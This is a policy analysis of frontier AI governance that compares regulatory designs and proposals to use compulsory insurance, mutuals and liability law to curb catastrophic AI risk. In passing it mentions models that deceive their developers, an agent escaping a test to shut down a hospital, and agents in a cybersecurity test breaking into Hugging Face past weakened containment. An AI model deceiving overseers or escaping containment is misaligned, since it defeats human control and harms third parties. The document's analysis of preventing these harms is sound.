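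The Cato Institute argues that the legal solution would slow a private regulator down, because each approval and appeal that makes it more accountable also takes time. Speed was one of the main reasons for choosing a private body. Cato would split the work between several specialized organizations. One for cybersecurity might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency and one for biology to the health department, while the government kept the power to suspend a model. This would match testers with officials who understand the danger. But a general-purpose model might need approval from several bodies, and no existing department is the obvious one to oversee models that deceive their own developers.

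### Secrets, access and trust

The Council on Foreign Relations article raises a problem that FINRA has never had, which is that an AI evaluator's findings could become national security secrets. The evaluator might discover that a model can break into power stations, and it would have advance access to every leading developer's models, so foreign spies would want to infiltrate it. If the government classified too much of the work, outsiders could not check the evaluator's conclusions, but if testers avoided sensitive subjects, the country might learn about a dangerous ability from an adversary.

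Evaluators would also need a legal right to see the models. At present a developer decides what to share, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement, and could withdraw access just when an evaluator had found something worrying. FINRA can bar a broker who refuses to hand over documents. An AI SRO would need a comparable power to compel access to models and internal records.

Even with full access, the experts say, there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Benchmarks quickly become too easy, published results often omit their uncertainty, and a certificate can become outdated when the developer changes the model. Hassabis's plan would begin with voluntary tests, partly to give evaluators time to improve their methods, but nobody could stop a dangerous release during that period.

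The public may also want protection from harms the body would not consider. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define which problems deserve a special regulator. Google would leave job losses, privacy and chatbots' effects on children to other laws. A narrow body could concentrate on the largest dangers, but it would deserve less trust if the industry cited it as a reason not to act on the others.

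### Rival designs

The main alternatives differ in who tests a model and who, if anyone, can stop its release.

| Design | Who tests or audits | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | The body, once its tests become compulsory |
| Dario Amodei's aviation-style regulator | Qualified outside testers | A federal agency, from the start |
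| OpenAI's plan | A federal testing center | Nobody except the developer |
| Pramila Jayapal's AI charters | Government testing facilities | The federal government, for high-risk systems |
| White House accord | Internal and external auditors | Nobody except the developer |

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve a new airliner's design before it can carry passengers. Outside testers would examine AI models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. A government agency could block a model or withdraw it from the market, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Because government officials would make the final decision, this design largely avoids the constitutional objections to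 FINRA.

A government AI agency would not necessarily end the government's dependence on the industry. The FAA lets aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work, including for Boeing's 737 Max. Two of those planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency that could not match the developers' salaries might also rely on their staff.

Anthropic's detailed proposals may also be weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that a draft bill the company privately gave lawmakers set such a high bar for blocking a model that critics doubted the government would ever use the power. The draft would also have let developers pay their own evaluators. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it.

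OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing center in the Commerce Department. CAISI would eventually have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Publicity might stop a company that cares about its reputation, but one that is short of money or far behind its rivals may care more about releasing the model. The plan also covers developers' internal use of models, through regular assessments by independent organizations.

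Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency with broader duties, including competition and data protection as well as safety. They argue that rules for a few frontier developers would leave out the cloud companies and data markets on which AI depends. Under Jayapal's still broader framework, Congress itself would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and charters would need renewal every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast. Such a system would give the public more control over the whole industry, but it could tie safety decisions to disputes over labor law and corporate structure. Thomas also thinks a new independent agency could take years to set up.

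A pause required by law would not depend on imperfect tests. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, asked developers to stop training more powerful models for six months and governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. Developers did not stop. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend work on a model is narrower, because the government would first have to identify an imminent catastrophic risk. A general pause would allow time for research into safer models and better tests, but it would delay useful products, and developers in other countries might continue.

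Others want lighter regulation. In March the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. The tech trade group CCIA estimates that replacing state AI laws with a federal standard would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that would be tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate relies on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

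A better argument for light rules is that regulators do not yet know which tests predict harm, so compulsory tests could cost a great deal without making anyone safer. Existing laws let a customer sue over a chatbot's false promise, and a new approval system would add little protection there. Those laws offer much less protection against a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

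## Using insurers to control the risks of frontier AI

A developer that hires its own safety auditor can choose the one most likely to approve its models. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, raises this objection to the FRONTIER Act, which would make the largest developers hire licensed private auditors. He would rather give the job to insurers, because an insurer that approves a dangerous developer would have to pay for part of any damage.

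Insurers have tested new technology before. In 1894 American fire insurers backed a laboratory to examine electrical equipment, then a new cause of fires. It became Underwriters Laboratories, and billions of products now carry its UL mark. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but Weil thinks the system still works because the person who buys a toaster is usually the person it could hurt. By contrast, a company that rents an AI agent has less reason to worry that the agent will break into someone else's computers.

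### How compulsory insurance could make a developer safer

Suppose a startup worth $200 million runs AI agents that have a 1% chance each year of doing $2 billion of damage to other companies. For $5 million a year, it could monitor the agents closely enough to halve that chance. This would prevent $10 million of expected damage a year, but the startup is judgment-proof, meaning it couldn't pay for all the damage it might cause. Because it has only $200 million to lose, monitoring would save it just $1 million a year on average, so it skips the monitoring.

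If the law makes the startup insure the full $2 billion, an insurer will charge at least the expected loss, which is $20 million a year without monitoring and $10 million with it. Monitoring its agents then saves the startup a net $5 million. If it cannot afford the remaining premium, it will have to close or do something less dangerous. Weil regards this as the system working as it should.

The insurer has a reason to prevent damage only if the startup would be liable for it. Under a negligence rule, the insurer can also save money by making the startup look careful. Trout considers this the worst way for the idea to fail. He cites research on insurers that coached employers more on avoiding discrimination lawsuits than on avoiding discrimination. Strict liability leaves less to gain from hiding carelessness, because the startup has to pay whether or not it was careful, but it does not help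 if nobody can trace an attack to the startup's agents.

The law has to make the insurance compulsory, because a company has little reason to insure damages beyond what it could pay itself when bankruptcy would spare it from paying them. A requirement that allowed broad exclusions would achieve little, since a startup could buy a policy that satisfied the law but did not cover cyberattacks. Large companies could also satisfy the requirement through "captives", insurance companies that cover only their owners. Google's parent company and Microsoft both own captives. A captive's losses stay within the group, and no outsider with money at stake examines the risk.

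Before selling a policy, an independent insurer can test a startup's AI agents, ask who can shut them down, and refuse coverage until the startup monitors them. Inspections are expensive, so insurers concentrate on their largest customers. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Competition can also discourage this work. If one insurer spends $3 million teaching the startup to contain its agents, a rival that spent nothing can offer the safer startup a lower price the next year.

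The premium then has to reflect how careful the customer is. In one study that Trout cites, American drivers who let an insurer monitor their driving became 30% safer. They had volunteered and were already safer than average, so compulsory monitoring might achieve less. Insurers can also underprice risks to win customers in a new market. Weil replies that an insurer that does this will pay for its mistake in claims. That is true of losses that happen every few months, but an underwriter could spend an entire career undercharging for a once-in-a-century disaster without facing a claim. AIG mispriced the credit default swaps it sold, even though its own money was at stake.

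After an accident, an insurer can learn which precautions failed and require better ones from all its customers. American anesthesiologists improved their safety practices by studying malpractice insurers' files on patients who had died or been injured. They had many similar cases to learn from, but the record of AI accidents is short, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to share their data. They also say governments should require companies to disclose severe AI incidents and should set up an anonymous system for reporting others, like the one NASA runs for aviation.

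### Trout's proposal for frontier developers

In his 2024 paper, Trout based a plan for AI on nuclear liability law. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and shuts down one hospital for an hour, and investigators conclude that it could have shut down hundreds. Even a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would have to compensate the hospital.

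Only the developer would be liable, and only up to a cap, as under the Price-Anderson Act. Developers would have to carry insurance, partly to correct for overconfidence. A founder who believes the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.01% would still have to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of, say, 1%.

In 2025 Trout argued that insurance is likely to make an industry safer only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that coverage creates. He considers insurance most promising for rare, catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the company's customers. If a chatbot gives bad advice, its users may switch to a competitor, so the developer already has a reason to improve it. Strangers harmed by an escaped agent can't put this pressure on the developer, because they aren't its customers.

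He compares two ways to write an insurance requirement.

| | The version he expects to achieve little | The version he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| What it must cover | Many kinds of harm, most of them small | Specific catastrophic risks that insurers usually exclude |
| Minimum limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
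| Who may sell it | Almost any insurer, including captives | Financially strong insurers, but no captives |
| How insurers would probably respond | Sell policies and wait for claims data | Study the risk before anything goes wrong |

Hardly any insurers would sell the recommended policy today. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer a limit of a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Coverage of $300 million would therefore cost $18 million to $30 million a year, while ordinary cyber insurance with the same limit would typically cost $150,000 to $1.5 million. Trout expects the market to fail for limits much above $500 million.

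Trout would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they did not, the government could require existing insurers to cover them jointly through a joint underwriting association. Either body would probably be the only seller of this insurance. It could then invest in safety research without losing the benefit to competitors, but under a negligence rule it might also prefer to keep standards low. Courts often judge a company against normal practice in its industry, so a better safety technique could make every customer that had not yet adopted it easier to sue. This is another reason he prefers strict liability.

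The proposal fits the $200 million startup better than the largest developers. A developer worth $50 billion can already pay for the first $2 billion of any damage, so a $2 billion policy moves that loss to the insurer without making the developer less judgment-proof. Correcting that would require a limit well above $50 billion, and no such coverage exists. For a company of that size, the case for compulsory insurance depends on whether an insurer would judge the danger more soberly than the company's own managers.

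Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and has backing from the Lloyd's market. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) discloses that he finished the research before joining and that the company did not pay for it.

### Inspections at nuclear plants

American Nuclear Insurers, the only seller of liability insurance for large American reactors, employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect the plants. It adjusts each plant's premium using an "Engineering Rating Factor" based on those inspections, and gives the operator its findings and recommendations.

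If ANI improves reactor safety, it probably does so through the problems its engineers notice rather than through the discount. A site with one reactor pays ANI about $1.1 million a year, so even a 20% discount would save it only $220,000, while a large reactor sells hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of electricity a year.

Operators also own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which mainly covers damage to their own plants and the cost of replacing lost power. NEIL requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO inspects each site with teams that include engineers from other plants, grades what they find, and spreads good practices through the industry.

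INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but it can embarrass the people who run one. In 1987 federal regulators at the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had been warning the company about the plant for years. After the shutdown, it took the unusual step of sharing its criticism with the company's board and the NRC, and the two top executives lost their jobs.

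Reddy, a Substack writer, attributes INPO's creation partly to the retrospective premiums that every operator owes after a large accident anywhere in the country. Operators had an even larger shared interest in avoiding a second Three Mile Island, which could have turned the public against all their plants.

American reactors have become much more reliable. They produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 but about 90% in most years since 2000, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. But the NRC tightened its rules and operators gained experience over the same period, so it is unclear from these trends how much the insurers or INPO contributed. Trout cites scholars who consider INPO very effective, but he does not estimate how many accidents it has prevented.

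The system has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressurized water. The corrosion had gone on for years even though the insurers, INPO and the NRC all oversaw the plant.

### Fuel tanks, oil wells and cyberattacks

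Insurers' effect on risk has been measured better for underground fuel tanks, which they once strongly disliked covering. In the 1990s Michigan ended a state fund that paid to clean up leaks, and tank owners turned to private insurers, which charged more for riskier tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White estimated in 2011 that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%. Insurers could see a tank's age and material, and owners could lower their premiums by replacing it.

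Judson Boomhower found in 2019 that small oil and gas producers in Texas did less environmental damage after the state required them to show they could pay for any they caused. They also produced less, and most of that production moved to larger companies with better records. This supports compulsory coverage as a remedy for judgment-proof firms, and suggests that pushing some of them out of business is part of how it works.

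Insurance doesn't always make people safer. A 2004 study that Trout cites found that traffic deaths rose because more drivers bought car insurance. Research on Chinese factories insured against routine pollution found either more pollution or only a small improvement. Trout concludes that insurance works better for large, rare accidents such as oil spills. That pattern favors his plan for AI, although insurers can inspect a fuel tank far more easily than a frontier model.

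Cyber insurance covers risks more like those of AI, and its record is weaker. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff use it in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) to warn against relying on insurers to make AI safe. Trout's article reports several of their findings and answers some of their criticism.

Suppose attackers enter a hospital's network through an outdated server. The insurer helps the hospital hire a lawyer, who brings in investigators. The lawyer may tell them not to write down how the attackers got in, because patients suing the hospital could use a written account as evidence. This can save the hospital and its insurer money, but the insurer's other customers with the same kind of server may never hear about the problem.

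Schwarcz and Wolff also point out that attackers change their tactics, which makes it hard for insurers to know which precautions will still work next year. Insurers often exclude potentially enormous losses from coverage, and then have no reason to prevent them. Many policies are also too small to justify much individual attention.

Cyber insurers have had some influence on their customers' security. After ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, which makes customers confirm a login with a second device. This precaution was already well known and easy for insurers to check, and they insisted on it only after losing a lot of money.

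The requirement Trout recommends would avoid some of these weaknesses, because one insurer would cover a few large customers and could not exclude the worst losses. Strict liability would give a developer less reason to hide evidence, but the developer might still worry about punitive damages, regulators and its share price. The plan would not stop attackers from adapting, so cyber insurance is a better guide than nuclear power to criminals misusing a developer's models, though nuclear power is the better guide to accidents inside the developer's own laboratory.

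### The proposals of 2026

In September, Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist of AIUC proposed that frontier developers form a mutual that would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani 2026), they argue that courts are too slow to manage the danger and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation.

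Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* cites an older example, the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin helped found in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build with brick and improved firefighters' equipment. In 1781 the mutual stopped insuring houses with trees in front of them, and within a few years dissatisfied owners had set up a rival that accepted trees. An AI mutual could enforce unpopular rules only if developers had nowhere else to buy the required coverage.

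Philadelphia's mutual could spread the cost of a fire across many houses, but five AI developers that shared a $10 billion loss equally would owe $2 billion each. If they used similar training methods, several might also cause losses at once. Such a mutual would be more useful for inspecting its members than for spreading their risks. But inspection by peers may be harder than it was for INPO. In the 1980s most electric utilities had a monopoly in their own area and lost nothing by helping one another. An engineer who inspected a rival AI developer could learn its secrets, and the engineer's employer might profit if he delayed the rival's next model.

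The "AI insurance stack" that Trout and colleagues proposed in July is meant for the much larger market of businesses that build or use AI agents. It has eight parts, from collecting incident data to handling claims. The paper predicts that companies could buy billions of dollars of coverage by 2030 if insurers cooperate. Its authors include employees of AIUC, the insurers QBE and Generali, and the broker Aon, all of which could profit from such a market. Others work at Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper notes that most of them do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

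One of its recommendations is that insurers should, for now, exclude losses they cannot handle, such as those from a failure at the company that supplies the underlying model. A retailer could then insure against its own agent's mistakes, but a fault that hit thousands of retailers at once might remain uninsured. The stack would therefore give businesses a reason to use agents carefully but put little pressure on the developer of a faulty frontier model.

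Allen, of the think tank CSIS, proposes four government interventions to speed up AI adoption, a goal that can conflict with making developers more careful. Cheap coverage would encourage more businesses to use AI, but a premium makes a dangerous developer more careful only if it is painfully high.

Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, would start by collecting estimates of AI losses, as the Treasury does for terrorism. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them and the government. Participation has been compulsory for all but the smallest insurers since 2017. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The estimated loss from an earlier scenario, in which attackers released radiation from nuclear plants, was more than $240 billion.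 Carpenter and two coauthors report that the terrorism program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) set out the theory behind the plan in an earlier paper, *Dark Speculation*. They argue that analysts cannot assign a probability to a disaster nobody has thought of. People tend to expect only the kinds of disaster they have already seen, which the paper calls the "Lucretius problem". Writing detailed scenarios and then estimating their cost would force insurers and officials to consider other kinds.

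Such an exercise would show how much a disaster might cost, but not how likely it is, and an insurer needs both to set a premium. The government would also have to ask for the total damage, because an insurer that excludes AI from all its policies could truthfully answer that a disaster would cost it nothing. Even so, Carpenter's plan could be useful before anyone agrees to sell insurance. If the scenario showed that hundreds of hospitals would lose the same AI model on the same day, the hospitals could arrange a replacement in advance.

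### Damage above the policy limit

After almost 70 years of experience, nuclear insurers offer only $500 million of coverage per site. Even if AI coverage reaches billions of dollars by 2030, as the stack's proponents predict, it would be far less than the $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States, according to an estimate cited by Weil. Trout and colleagues accept that ordinary insurance cannot cover biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure or loss of control over AI. For these risks, they suggest a mutual insurer, catastrophe bonds, special liability laws and government backstops.

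In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes three tiers of coverage: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance for the largest. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) favor catastrophe bonds, which they think could also push developers to adopt stricter safety standards. Both plans would make more money available to victims, but losses above a certain limit would still be uncovered.

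An insurer has little reason to prevent damage above the policy's limit. Suppose it covers a developer for up to $2 billion. Each year there is a 1% chance of an accident that costs $2 billion and a 0.01% chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The table shows what three precautions would save per year on average.

| Precaution | Saving for the insurer | Saving for society |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of the accident | $10 million | $10 million |
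| Halves the chance of the disaster | $100,000 | $50 million |
| Halves both chances | $10.1 million | $60 million |

The disaster accounts for five-sixths of the expected harm to society but only about 1% of the insurer's expected payments. An insurer would not pay $1 million for the second precaution, although society would gain $50 million from it. It would insist on the third if it cost $8 million, but not if it cost $30 million. Trout expects insurers to work harder when a loss could ruin them. But the accident would also ruin an insurer with $2 billion in capital, and the other $998 billion in losses from the disaster would make no difference to its owners.

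Weil agrees that extreme risks would barely affect premiums. He still expects insurance to reduce them, because many of the precautions that prevent ordinary claims also make a disaster less likely. These include protecting models from thieves, containing them during tests and monitoring agents. He cites a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Weakened safeguards and poor containment made the attack possible, and the same failures could lead to something much worse.

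Measures against biological weapons overlap less with those that reduce ordinary claims. A developer could train its model to refuse detailed questions about altering viruses, but this would prevent few ordinary claims and might drive away biologists who pay to use the model. The insurer would have no financial reason to demand such training, and might even make matters worse by encouraging the developer to move safety researchers from rare dangers to the everyday mistakes that lead to lawsuits.

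Weil would therefore require insurers to publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, while the government continued to oversee dangers that premiums do not reflect. An insurer's engineers might then report a weakness that could cause a trillion-dollar disaster, even though their employer would lose very little by ignoring it. Someone else would need the authority to act on the report, as the NRC had when it closed Peach Bottom.

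### Putting a price on dangerous pathogen research

Biologists face a similar problem when they alter viruses to learn how a pandemic might begin. The research could help prevent a pandemic, but a laboratory accident could start one. In 2017 Sebastian Farquhar, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposed adding the expected cost of such accidents to the price of each project. Suppose one team asks for $1 million to run an experiment with an expected accident cost of $500,000, while another can answer the same question safely for $1.2 million. A funder that compares only budgets will choose the first team, but including the accident cost raises the first project's price to $1.5 million and makes the second cheaper.

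The price of the risk could come from compulsory liability insurance or from a risk assessment that the government commissions. An assessed price can include damage far above any insurer's limit, because nobody has to keep trillions of dollars ready to pay for it. This charge works like Shavell's tax on risk, and a government could charge AI developers in the same way. The charge would give the laboratory a reason to be careful but would not guarantee that victims got paid.

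Experts disagree widely about what the price should be. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of work on easily spread flu viruses in one laboratory had between a 0.01% and a 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had done such experiments, calculated a chance of less than one in a billion. If a pandemic costs $16 trillion, the first estimate implies a charge of $1.6 billion to $16 billion per year, and the second implies less than $16,000. The laboratory could easily afford the second charge, but the first would force it to close. A funder that cannot tell which estimate is right can still ask whether the team could answer its research question with a virus that does not spread between people.
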